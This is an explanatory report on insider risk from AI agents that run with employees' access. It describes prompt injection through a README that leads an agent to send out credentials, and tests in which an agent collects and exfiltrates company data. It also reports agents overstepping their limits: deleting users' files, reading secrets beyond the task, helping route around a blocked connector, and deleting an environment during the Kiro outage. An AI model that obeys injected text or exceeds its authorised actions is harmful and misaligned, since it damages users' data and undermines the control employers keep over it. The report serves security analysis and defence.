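# Insider threats from AI agents on employee machines, and how enterprises contain them

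## What is an insider threat, and what access does an agent on an employee's machine have?

An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access to an organisation harms it, on purpose or not. The term covers both the engineer who copies source code before joining a competitor and the clerk who emails a salary spreadsheet to the wrong address. Security teams treat such cases separately from ordinary hacking because the person already has a login or a badge and doesn't need to break in.

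AI agents have added a new kind of insider threat. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act in several steps, such as running commands or editing files. Two kinds now run on staff computers. A coding agent reads and changes software projects and runs commands, usually from a developer's terminal or editor, while a desktop agent works with an employee's documents, browser and business applications. Both have inherited access, meaning the files, logins and permissions that an agent can use because it runs as the employee. An agent could therefore, in principle, do most of the damage that a trusted employee could do from that computer. It might do so because the employee directs it to, because it makes a mistake or oversteps, or because an outsider finds a way to steer it.

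This kind of access has grown quickly at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *How we contain Claude across products* says the company's engineers would have refused twelve months earlier to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Anthropic builds agents and is bound to adopt them early, so this is weak evidence about the average employer.

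### Who counts as an insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes guidance for companies and public bodies that run insider-threat programmes. In *Defining Insider Threats*, it describes an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. This includes former employees, contractors, vendors, repair staff and anyone to whom the organisation has supplied a computer. An insider threat is the potential for such a person to use that access, or an understanding of the organisation, to harm it. This wording predates CISA's September 2026 revision of its longer guide.

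CISA then sorts insiders mostly by intent. A negligent insider generally knows the rules and ignores them, for instance by putting off security updates. An accidental insider makes a mistake, such as mistyping an address or opening an infected attachment. An intentional insider acts for gain or out of a grievance. CISA also includes collusive insiders, who work with someone outside the organization, and third parties such as contractors. MeriTalk's *CISA Publishes Insider Threat Management Resource* describes a shorter CISA infographic from January 2026 that lists only calculated harm and unintentional mistakes.

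Security vendors often categorize insider threats differently from CISA. Alger (2026), in *Security Experts Discuss CISA's Insider Threat Guide Updates*, quotes five security company executives, including Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged accounts. Haber divides incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised, where compromised means that an attacker has taken over an employee's credentials or device. CISA has no separate category for this. It counts an employee who falls for a phishing email as an accidental insider, and the attacker who then uses the stolen login is strictly speaking an outsider. The compromised category is useful for agents because an outsider may be able to redirect an agent without stealing a login.

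According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), research cited by CISA put the average annualised cost of insider incidents at $17.4 million in 2024, up from $16.2 million a year before, and the average time to contain an incident at 81 days. These averages cover all insider incidents and do not separate out those involving AI agents.

### Why the access is hard to take away

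The usual remedies work poorly against insider risk because employees need the same access to do their jobs that they could use to cause harm. Haber gives the example of an employee who downloads customer records or opens source code repositories, which may simply be part of the job. Mika Aalto, head of the security-training company Hoxhunt, says that to a traditional security tool, an employee downloading 50 files for a weekend presentation looks much like one stealing 50 files. Both men sell products for this problem, but the difficulty does not depend on their word, since a bank's fraud analyst cannot investigate accounts without seeing them.

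The standard answer is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. Haber would add a time limit, so that permissions lapse when the task ends. A developer doesn't need access to the payroll system, for example, so removing it prevents a possible loss without affecting their work. But least privilege can't remove the risk from access that the job requires. Someone whose job is to change the payment code can still break it or insert malicious code.

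### One request, step by step

Suppose that a developer types into a coding agent: "The login tests are failing. Find out why and fix it."

The agent program on the laptop combines this sentence with standing instructions from its maker, a description of each available tool and perhaps some project files. It sends all of this to the language model, which usually runs on the AI company's servers. The model returns text. Some of it may be prose for the developer, and some may be a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs in a fixed format. For example, a tool call might name the shell tool, which runs typed commands, and supply the command that runs the project's tests. At this stage, the laptop has not yet run the command.

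Next, the agent program checks the tool call against its own rules. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched, it could read files freely but had to show an approval prompt, which asks the user for permission, before writing files, running shell commands or using the network. If the user approves the action, or the rules already allow it, the program passes the command to the operating system.

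On ordinary desktop systems, a new process runs by default under the same user account as the program that started it. An agent launched by a developer therefore runs under the developer's account, as does any test command the agent runs and any program that command starts. When one of these processes opens a file, the operating system checks the file's permissions against that account. The check is the same whether a person typed the command or a model generated it. By default, each process also inherits environment variables, which are named values passed from a program to the programs it starts. Developers often keep the keys to online services in these variables.

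The agent program receives the output, perhaps forty lines of error messages, adds it to the conversation, and sends everything to the model again. The model produces another tool call to open a file, then one to change a line, then one to rerun the tests. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer.

A word processor also runs with the employee's permissions, but it causes little worry because the employee picks nearly all of its actions. An agent can turn one sentence of instruction into dozens of commands that the employee never chose individually and may not have read. Each result goes back to the model as text, so the contents of a file or web page can influence the next command.

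By default, an agent can do at most what the employee's permissions allow, and some actions are restricted further. Changes to the system itself normally require administrator rights. macOS requires separate permission before a program can open certain personal folders, though commands run from the terminal generally share any such permission the terminal has. A sandbox can restrict the agent much more by using software to limit which files, programs and network destinations a process can reach.

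### What is within reach on a laptop

A developer's machine holds source code, often for several products and with the full history of changes. It usually also holds saved credentials. For example, the command-line tools for Amazon's cloud service can keep access keys in a plain file in the user's home folder, where a program running as that user can ordinarily read them. With those keys, a program on the laptop can reach databases and servers in a data centre.

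Office staff have less code on their machines but more browser sessions, mail, shared files and connectors. Their browsers store session tokens, which keep them logged in to sites such as payroll or the sales database without re-entering a password. Browsers encrypt these tokens, but an agent that operates the browser doesn't need to extract them because the site is already open. An agent with access to mail can read years of correspondence and send information out. Shared drives often appear on the laptop as ordinary folders, so deleting a file there may delete every colleague's copy. Connectors link an agent to other services or local programs, often through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They can give an agent access to the company's chat, calendar or customer records even when no copy exists on the disk.

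Employees normally don't use much of this access. An employee may have permission to open thousands of shared documents and never look at most of them, but an agent can search them all during a single task.

Hardik Goel of Microsoft offers a compact way to describe the problem. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, models an agent as

A = (M, T, E, P)

where M is the language model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which the tools run, and P the authority and privileges available to the agent. Security risk arises, in his account, when P exceeds the minimum that the task requires and the excess passes through the tools. For the failing login tests, the minimum is permission to read and change one project and to run its tests. P on an ordinary laptop includes that project plus the cloud keys, the mail and the shared drives. The excess is nearly everything.

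Goel identifies two sources of excess access. The first is a tool more powerful than the task requires, such as a full shell when the agent only needs to read and write files. The second is what he calls ambient authority, meaning credentials, network access and system privileges that nobody deliberately granted the agent but that are available in its environment. He tested both with a small agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, running each scenario ten times without defences. The agent used the shell unnecessarily in 40% of runs, and in the ambient authority scenario it accessed secrets in environment variables in every run. Ten runs of a scenario designed to bring out the failure, with one model, are enough to show that it happens but not to estimate how often it happens in an office.

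An agent's excess access also extends beyond the employee's machine. Software companies test and release their code through automated pipelines, which commonly have production credentials that no developer's laptop holds. Goel points out that an agent able to trigger a pipeline gains indirect use of the pipeline's powers, even if the agent runs in a tightly restricted environment.

Inherited access also exposes an agent to what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority is induced to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Goel describes an attacker who writes instructions into a software project's README, its introductory text file. A developer's agent reads the file during routine analysis, follows the instructions, and sends the developer's credentials to a server the attacker controls. The attacker needs neither a software bug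 nor prior access to the credentials, because the agent already has that access. This is a form of prompt injection, in which instructions placed in material an agent reads, or in a prompt given to its user, make the agent serve an attacker's purpose.

### Chatbots and agents on remote servers

A chatbot with no tools takes in text and returns text. It cannot open files, so company data reaches it only when somebody pastes or uploads it. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, under a temporary exception from the agency's parent department. This is an older kind of insider problem, in which a person selects each document that leaves the organisation.

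An agent on a remote server falls between the chatbot and the local agent. When Claude runs code inside claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, it uses an isolated container on the company's servers, not the employee's computer, and file storage lasts only for the session. Anthropic says this isolation keeps the potential damage minimal but also limits the agent's usefulness, since the agent has no lasting workspace and cannot see the user's files. Claude Code, by contrast, runs on the user's machine with access to files, shell and network, and Anthropic's engineers argue that coding agents would be of limited use without this access.

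Moving an agent off the laptop does not solve the problem, because the agent's location matters less than the credentials available to it. Goel's paper is about cloud-hosted agents throughout, and the ambient authority he worries about is the server's. In one of his scenarios, a company-wide assistant runs under the organisation's own credentials, so an employee can use it to get the contents of a repository he has no permission to see. That remote agent exposes more than a local one would. Claude.ai can also reach outside accounts through connectors, without touching the laptop.

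### Three causes of the same damage

Anthropic sorts the security risks of its agents into three groups. User misuse means a person directs the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. Model misbehaviour means the agent takes a harmful action nobody asked for. External attackers work through the tools, files or network connections the agent uses, by prompt injection or by conventional attacks on the software around the model.

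These groups overlap with the insider categories without matching them neatly.

| What goes wrong | CISA's type | Haber's category | Anthropic's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee uses the agent to steal or sabotage | Intentional | Malicious | User misuse |
| An employee gives a careless or ill-understood instruction | Negligent or accidental | Negligent | User misuse |
| The agent does harm that nobody requested | No clear equivalent | No clear equivalent | Model misbehaviour |
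| An outsider steers the agent | Accidental, if an employee fell for a trick | Compromised | External attackers |

The third row describes a new kind of case. Suppose the developer's request about the login tests ends with the agent deleting a shared test database. The developer did not want this, broke no rule and may not have been careless, unless using the agent at all was careless. An investigator using CISA's categories would probably record the deletion as an accident under the developer's name. That record would correctly show whose permissions the agent used, but it would not help explain why the agent deleted the database.

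How to prevent an incident depends largely on its cause. Training users can reduce careless instructions, but it doesn't stop an agent from misreading a sensible one. Some controls work regardless of cause. Anthropic gives the example of keeping a credential out of the agent's environment, so nobody can extract it from there, whether the attempt starts with the user, the model or an attacker.

### Is the agent itself an insider?

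So far the insider has been the employee, and the agent has extended the employee's reach. Some security specialists want to count the agent itself as an insider. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer argue for this in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary that gives their own view and was published by RUSI, a defence and security institute in London. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust. Trusting someone means giving that person access to things of value, and the person betrays that trust by exploiting the access, or intending to, for unauthorised purposes. Martin and Mercer argue that the definition fits AI systems if "person" is replaced with "entity".

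Martin and Mercer support the substitution by arguing that AI systems, like staff, vary in trustworthiness, sometimes cause harm unwittingly, and can be subverted by criminals or hostile states. They would therefore apply the scheme that personnel-security teams use for people, with checks such as vetting before granting trust, measures such as continuous monitoring afterwards, and governance to support both. They also expect AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones, because an AI system can take in more information and is better at spotting the patterns that would help it avoid detection.

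The substitution works better for access than for betrayal. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake has not exploited anything for an unauthorised purpose, so Martin and Mercer's definition, read strictly, leaves out one of the most likely cases. CISA's definition covers unintended harm but applies only to persons.

The insider threat label may also be less useful for agents than for people. CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* describes assessing whether a person of concern has the interest, motive and ability to attempt a damaging act. Ability is easy enough to assess in an agent. Interest and motive are much harder to assess when the agent was working normally until it read a poisoned web page ten seconds ago, and there is no soured relationship with a manager for colleagues to notice. Martin and Mercer partly agree. They write that the early warning signs of an AI insider are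 even harder to specify than those of a human one, and that many personnel security practices have little solid evidence behind them even for people. That weakens the case for extending those practices to software. They also acknowledged in 2025 that few real cases had come to light.

Vendors have adopted the broader definition with fewer reservations. Haber and Rex Booth, SailPoint's security chief, both count AI agents with delegated privileges as insiders. Their companies sell tools for managing identities and permissions, and each agent counted as an insider is one more identity for a customer to manage. They still have a practical point, because somebody must decide what an agent may reach, review that decision and withdraw the access later, and an agent that uses an employee's login tends to bypass all three steps. Anthropic's engineers leave open whether agents should have their own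 identities. Treating the employee as the insider correctly describes what an agent on a laptop can access, but it assigns responsibility poorly when the agent did something that no human wanted.

CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on September 9, 2026, for the first time since 2020, but according to most press accounts it did not try to settle the terminology. Infosecurity Magazine reported CISA as saying that the new material covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, and ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* described it similarly. SecureWorld noted that the guide does not cover the risk from agents and machine identities, but called the narrower scope a reasonable place to start.

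Security Today gives a broader account of the AI section, which suggests that the section covers more than the phrase about deception implies. Its account includes insiders with privileged access who poison a model's training data, alter its parameters or expose sensitive information through unapproved AI systems, as well as outsiders who use AI-written phishing messages and deepfakes. But the insider in each of these examples is a person who tampers with an AI system or feeds it data, and none of the four outlets reports any advice on an agent that acts under an employee's login. The closest advice is a general principle in ExecutiveGov's summary of the guide, which says that an effective programme controls and tracks access to limit harm from both deliberate and accidental actions. An organisation can apply that principle to an agent without first deciding whether the agent is an insider.

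## How much does an agent help an employee who means harm?

An employee who sets out to steal or sabotage already has a login, so they don't need an agent to get in. But an agent could make up for a lack of technical skill, save time, gather material from more applications than the employee would get through alone, or make it harder to establish afterwards who did what. A security vendor's tests and an American prosecution over deleted government databases provide some evidence on all four possibilities, but not enough to settle any of them.

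Malice accounts for the smaller part of insider losses. CSO Online's *Fired employee sought AI help to hide deletion of hosting firm's customer* (2026) cites a Ponemon Institute study that attributed 27% of the previous year's losses to malicious activity and 53% to negligence and mistakes. DTEX, which sells software for monitoring insider risk, commissioned that study and also ran the tests.

### DTEX's tests with Claude Cowork

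Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent. A feature called Dispatch lets the user send it instructions from a phone, and a browser plugin lets it work on websites where the user has already logged in. *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* describes how DTEX's researchers used these tools as an insider might.

One task started in Salesforce, which companies use to track customers and sales. The agent had to summarise the deals that the company was at risk of losing and put the summary in an Outlook email. It got the summary from Salesforce's own AI assistant, Agentforce, and pasted it into a draft. This took 24 minutes, and the run stopped at the draft. In another task, which took 10 minutes, the agent bundled selected files from the computer into an archive and transferred it through the Cowork application to Anthropic's file service. A thief would still have to collect the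 archive from there, a step that DTEX does not describe.

The researchers used simple, single-turn prompts (one message with no back-and-forth), according to CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat*. They exploited no software flaw and relied only on the access the agent inherited from the employee. CyberScoop says the researchers spent 10 to 30 minutes preparing to take the data out, but DTEX says it timed each run from start to finish. If so, the agent may have been working unattended for much of that time.

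DTEX concludes that an agent directed from a phone can scout for data, collect it, send it out and conceal its activity in under half an hour, although it says it did not try to simulate a complete theft. In neither of the runs it describes did the agent conceal its activity, and only the file-archive run ended with a transfer. The conclusion needs stronger evidence, especially because it gives customers who believe it a reason to buy DTEX's product.

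### Skill, and the deleted government databases

DTEX also claims that agents let more people do serious damage by lowering the skill required. Its tests provide little evidence about this, because they involved tasks most office workers can already do, such as pasting text into an email or zipping a folder. Skill matters more for something like wiping a database server and removing the traces.

The US Justice Department brought a case against the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who worked for a Washington contractor. The contractor, which TechSpot identifies as Opexus, supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. It fired both men in an online meeting on February 18, 2025. It disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m. but left Muneeb's working.

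The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) alleges that Muneeb then gave the command to delete a first database at about 4:56 p.m. and deleted one belonging to the Department of Homeland Security at 4:58. At 4:59 he allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear system logs from database servers after deleting databases, and at 5:44 he allegedly asked a similar question about Windows server logs. Prosecutors say he had deleted about 96 databases by 5:52.

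The deletions began three minutes before the first AI question in the indictment. Prosecutors allege, in general terms, that the brothers turned to the AI tool when they didn't know the database commands they needed, but both questions they list are about removing evidence. They also don't allege that the tool ran any command itself. CSO Online presumes that it was a public chatbot. If the allegations are right, the case shows a man taking a chatbot's advice and then typing the commands himself, rather than an agent acting on a company machine.

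It is hard to say how much of this has been proven. The U.S. Department of Justice's December 2025 announcement of the arrests, *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*, includes the standard reminder that an indictment is merely an allegation. The department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, reports that Muneeb pleaded guilty on April 15, 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, and lists his sentencing for December 16. He had signed a statement of facts that included the AI questions, but CSO Online reported that by May he was disputing that statement and trying to have the charges dismissed.

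Sohaib signed a plea agreement and a statement of facts on the same day, then backed out partway through the hearing. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) allowed prosecutors to use a redacted version of his statement at trial. A jury convicted him on May 7 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*, does not mention an AI tool. None of those offences requires one, so the verdict does not establish what the AI contributed. The strongest evidence that the AI was asked the questions is an admission, which the man who made it now contests.

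Even if he did ask them, the help was probably small. Musa Ishaq, an analyst at DTEX, told CSO Online that "AI did not give them a new capability", since the brothers already had the access and the intent. He thinks it turned several minutes of research into seconds. Ishaq also said that AI dramatically amplifies what insiders can do, but the effect he describes in this case is modest. The technology analyst Robert Enderle drew a stronger conclusion from the same facts, that the barrier to sophisticated sabotage is dropping.

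That barrier was already fairly low. TechRadar reports that a quality-assurance worker in Singapore deleted all 180 of the IT company NCS's test servers in 2023, after it had fired him for poor performance. He used scripts that he had found on Google and improved. He too had a login that the company forgot to cancel, and he went to jail.

An agent could in principle help more than a search engine or a chatbot, because it can run commands, read the error messages and try again. This might let an accountant who has never opened a terminal wipe a server. But the Akhters and the man in Singapore all worked in IT, and none of the three is known to have used an agent. DTEX's public advisory doesn't give the wording of its prompts, so it's unclear whether the agent would have helped someone who openly stated a malicious purpose.

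### Couldn't the employee just copy the files by hand?

The obvious objection to DTEX's tests is that a malicious employee may not need an agent, and the Akhter case gives a rough baseline for comparison. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Muneeb Akhter plugged a USB drive into a company laptop at about 6:22 p.m. and had copied about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission by 6:28. That is about 300 files a minute, and the department does not mention AI in this step. DTEX's agent took 10 minutes to produce its archive.

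The comparison is loose because DTEX doesn't say how many files its agent handled, and sending an archive over a network differs from filling a USB drive. Still, these figures don't suggest that an agent is faster than a person with a USB drive. The agent also seems to have no advantage in the Salesforce task, since an employee with the same login could ask Agentforce for the summary and paste it into an email, probably in well under 24 minutes.

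DTEX's comparison over time is an estimate that Alex Desmond, its director of insider threat intelligence and innovation, gave CyberScoop in an interview. He said that attacks now take 30 or 10 minutes, depending on the task, and that six months earlier the figure "was a couple of hours". He was speaking about cyberattacks generally, including how quickly intruders get from entering a network to releasing ransomware. DTEX does not report running its two tasks by hand or with an older agent. *Agentic AI can move data in under 30 minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) also gives the two timings without a comparison.

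An agent can clearly reduce the attention a theft requires. The employee sends one message and is then free to sit in a meeting for 24 minutes. That helps little if the employee wants a single folder, but it could help a lot if they want the price terms from every contract on a shared drive. Reading thousands of contracts by hand would take weeks, and few thieves would bother. DTEX's *Detecting Agentic AI on Endpoints Before Data Exfiltration* describes agents that run continuously in the background and take instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. An agent like that could work through a long job overnight. DTEX timed only short jobs, where the agent's advantage is smallest.

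So the objection holds for what DTEX timed, but it is much weaker where the data is protected by how tedious it is to go through.

### Reach within and beyond the employee's permissions

DTEX found that Cowork, using only the employee's own permissions, could access company data in SharePoint and OneDrive, Outlook mail, Salesforce records and any file on the computer that the employee could read. The browser plugin worked inside the employee's existing Salesforce session, so it never had to pass a login check, which DTEX says is often the biggest hurdle for automation. Without an agent, an insider who wanted to automate the same collection would have to write code for each service and get it past each login.

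An agent can also summarize company data before an employee steals it. A full export of the sales database is large and may stand out, but a short summary of which customers are about to leave fits in an email and might be more useful to a competitor. An employee with enough time to read the records could write that summary without an agent.

The objection that a malicious employee could do the same harm by hand fails when the agent has permissions that the employee lacks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes a hypothetical case in which an organisation sets up an agent to install security patches on company devices and gives it broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to patch every device and clean up the firewall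 logs while doing so, and it does both.

If the insider had tried to delete those logs himself, the system would presumably have refused, because he is outside the privileged IT group. When he asks the agent to do it, the system checks the agent's account, which is allowed to write almost anywhere. Nothing checks whether he has the right to delete logs. This is the confused deputy problem again, with an employee as the attacker, as in Goel's example of the company-wide assistant.

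The wording of the request makes it hard to catch, because administrators routinely install patches and clear old logs. An agent that refused every request to clear logs would be a nuisance to its users. But firewall logs record network connections, so deleting them could hide a theft that the insider carried out some other way. The organisation could defeat the request either by excluding logs from the agent's write access or by having the system check the requester's own rights before each action.

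The six agencies offer this as an illustration and don't link it to a real incident. Their other, more mundane examples of excessive permissions are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. An employee with a grudge could do a fair amount of harm with either. Unlike the laptop agents in DTEX's tests, these agents have authority of their own, granted by the organisation. Agents with such authority add the most to what a malicious employee could do alone.

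### Workers hired under false identities

Desmond thinks agents worsen a problem that employers already have. CyberScoop reports that over the past few years, large numbers of people secretly working for the North Korean government have applied for jobs at western IT and cybersecurity companies. Their salaries help the government evade sanctions and fund its nuclear programme, and the jobs can also give the workers access to sensitive data. Desmond argues that such a worker enters the company legitimately, and that an employer who also gives them AI tools makes its data easier to steal.

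Hiring checks are supposed to keep out people who mean harm. If one gets through, the company gives him a laptop, accounts and perhaps an agent. A new employee doesn't yet know where the valuable material is, and asking colleagues might attract attention. An agent that can search the shared drives could let him find it without asking anyone.

Desmond describes a possibility, and CyberScoop reports no case in which a North Korean worker used an employer's agent to steal anything. A worker who is there mainly for the salary also has good reason not to steal, since getting caught would end it. The agent would matter most for a worker whose handlers want the data more than the wages.

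### Who gave the order?

When a laptop agent copies a file under the employee's account, investigators still have to establish whether the employee meant it to happen. DTEX's tests show how this could be hard to determine. The researchers gave their instructions on a phone, so the monitoring software on the computer could not record them. DTEX also had no direct view of which files the agent read, and the computer's records attributed the new archive to the core of Windows instead of to Cowork. An employee faced with such a record could claim to have asked for something harmless and blame the agent for the rest. CyberScoop points out that a company that keeps no log of prompts may be unable to tell whether the agent acted on its own or followed a malicious instruction. Investigators cannot settle the matter by giving the agent the same prompt again, either. The Australian Signals Directorate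 and its partners warn that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because both the model's output and the material it works with vary.

Using an agent can also leave evidence that helps investigators. Cowork started programs in a similar pattern in every DTEX test, which gives investigators a way to recognise its work. Instructions sent from a phone aren't always hidden either. In its earlier research on an agent called OpenClaw, DTEX could read the full text of instructions sent through a messaging app, because the computer's record of running programs contained it. The Akhter indictment also quotes what Muneeb allegedly typed into the AI tool, timed to the minute. If someone keeps the record, asking an AI for help may leave a written description of what the employee wanted, which copying files by hand doesn't.

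### What a fair comparison would measure

DTEX's tests have no comparison group. A proper experiment would give volunteers identical accounts at a mock company and ask them all to attempt the same theft or act of sabotage. Some would work by hand with a search engine, others could also consult a chatbot, and the rest would have an agent. Without the chatbot group, researchers would credit the agent with help that people can already get from a chatbot's advice.

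The volunteers should include both office staff and engineers. If agents replace skill, the gap in results between the two groups should be smaller when they have an agent. Researchers would need to record the time each person spends working separately from the total time the task takes, since an agent may greatly reduce the person's work without finishing the task any sooner. They would count how many systems each volunteer got into, and whether any lay outside that volunteer's own permissions. They would also record failures, because an agent that refuses the request, or archives the wrong folder and sets off an alarm, makes the thief's job harder. Afterwards, investigators who don't know which volunteers had an agent would examine the records and try to work out who ordered what. Each task would need many repetitions because an agent's behaviour varies so much.

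DTEX didn't run such an experiment or cite one by anyone else. Its researchers gave the instructions, and it doesn't say how many times they repeated each task. It could provide some of the missing evidence with little effort by timing the same researchers doing both tasks by hand.

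## How can an agent do an insider's damage by mistake or on its own initiative?

An agent can also do damage that nobody wanted. It may misread the task and delete a different folder from the one it was asked to tidy. It may understand the task but go further than the user authorised, for example by using a colleague's password when its own login fails. Or it may conclude that the organisation is doing something wrong, or is about to replace it, and act against the organisation. Misreading and overreach have already caused losses, while nearly all the evidence of agents acting against an employer comes from simulations.

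### Deleted files

In October 2025, a developer named Mike Wolak filed a public bug report after Claude Code deleted every file his user account owned. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026), the agent ran a deletion command that started from the top of the file system. The command couldn't delete the operating system's folders because Wolak's account had no right to change them, and his logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for those folders. He hadn't switched off Claude Code's approval system, but Docker says the system failed to detect what the command would delete. Anthropic labelled the report as a bug and a security matter. Docker doesn't mention a fix. It recommends confining agents to the project folder and sells sandboxes for that purpose.

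A Reddit user described a similar loss that December, caused by a small error. The user had asked Claude Code to clean up an old project, and it produced a deletion command that listed three named folders and then `~/`, which is shorthand for the user's entire home folder. The user permanently lost documents and saved passwords.

Nick Davidov, who founded a venture capital firm, asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to touch only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files, using terminal commands that bypass the Trash. It's hard to tell from the outside whether the agent mistook the photos for clutter or exceeded a limit it had recognised. Davidov recovered them because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. Anthropic lists a folder setting for Cowork that allows reading and writing but not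 deleting, which should prevent this kind of loss if someone selects it beforehand.

Davidov's case involved a family computer, and Docker doesn't say whether the other two machines belonged to an employer. On a work laptop, the same commands could also have reached shared drives.

### Leaked credentials and a way round a block

The security company NordLayer described two workplace cases in November 2026. In the first, as TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports, a quality-assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. Following the project's written instructions, the assistant looked in a configuration file for an access token to GitLab, a service that stores source code. The same file held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant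 read the whole file and sent its contents to the outside AI service that ran the model.

When the assistant then started work on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials. TechRadar doesn't say whether the engineer did so, and reports no misuse of the passwords. Whoever had stored the secrets together and pointed the assistant at them was mostly to blame for it reading the original file. The later search was overreach, since nobody had told the assistant to look anywhere else.

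In the second case, an employee wanted an assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, the company's internal documentation site, but the approved connector appeared to block access. The employee asked whether an API token, a key that lets a program log in directly, would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The employee proposed this route, although TechRadar presents the case as an agent bypassing company restrictions. The assistant may have been unable to tell whether the block was a policy or a fault. Such a token often carries its owner's permissions, so the employee may have reached only pages they could already open in a browser. TechRadar reports no specific loss or repair, and suggests that companies offer approved routes as well as restrictions.

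NordLayer found both cases with its own product, AI Scout, and TechRadar doesn't name the companies involved, so outsiders can't check the details. A count by Apiiro, another security vendor, gives a better sense of the scale of accidental leaks. When a developer answers an approval prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. Publishing the folder can then expose the password. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro found such files in 103,617 public repositories and live secrets in 1,994 of them, or about 2%. Most belonged to individuals, but 63 organisations were also affected. Claude Code tries to keep the file out of published code by adding it to an exclusion list on the developer's machine, but that list isn't copied with the project.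 Anthropic says it is looking into ways to prevent the problem.

### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an outage in Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their cloud spending, after its engineers used Kiro, the company's own coding agent. The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The sources said it lasted 13 hours. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats their central claim, that Kiro chose to delete and re-create the environment the service ran in. One source said the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", according to PC Gamer.

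Amazon attributes the outage to user error in the form of a misconfigured role (the set of permissions someone works under). It told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action. Amazon says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, though The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule applies to agents.

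Amazon also says the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. The Decoder reported a narrower reply, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. The misconfigured role explains why someone could delete the environment, but not why anyone would do so to fix a small problem. Amazon's published explanation doesn't address whether Kiro chose the deletion. If Kiro normally asks for approval before acting, either an engineer approved the deletion or somebody had configured Kiro not to ask. Docker treats the introduction of peer review as a sign that the agent was at fault, but peer review is also an ordinary remedy for a person with too much access, and it would catch a rash deletion whether the engineer or the agent proposed it.

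### How often agents overreach

Incidents like these don't show how common overreach is. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 harmless tasks that each gave an agent a chance to overreach. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup that holds the only copy of the production credentials. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents tested deleted the credentials.

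The researchers define an overeager action, *op*, as one where

op ∉ A and (W ≠ ∅ or D ∩ R ≠ ∅)

Here A is the set of actions that the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. W is whatever the action changes, D is the data it reads, and R is a list of sensitive places, such as the folder that holds login keys. An agent can therefore overreach just by reading something.

In tests totalling about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI overreached 5.4% to 27.7% of the time, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overreached 0.2% to 4.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on which product it ran in, so an employer's choice of agent software may matter more than its choice of model. These rates are probably higher than an office would see, because the researchers chose scenarios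 that separate cautious from reckless behaviour and ran them with permission gates disabled.

### Why written instructions do not bind an agent

Written limits can greatly reduce overreach, at least on short tasks whose risks somebody foresaw. When Qu and colleagues included a statement of what the user had consented to, Claude Code never overreached in the paired trials. Removing only that statement raised the overreach rate to 17.1%. They treat this as a problem for test design, since an agent that reads the limits no longer has to infer them, but the result is encouraging for employers.

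But an instruction is only part of the text from which the model produces its next tool call. The instruction "never delete the database" makes a deletion less likely, but if the model produces the command anyway, it runs with the account's permissions without being checked against the instruction. A file permission applies regardless of the model's instructions.

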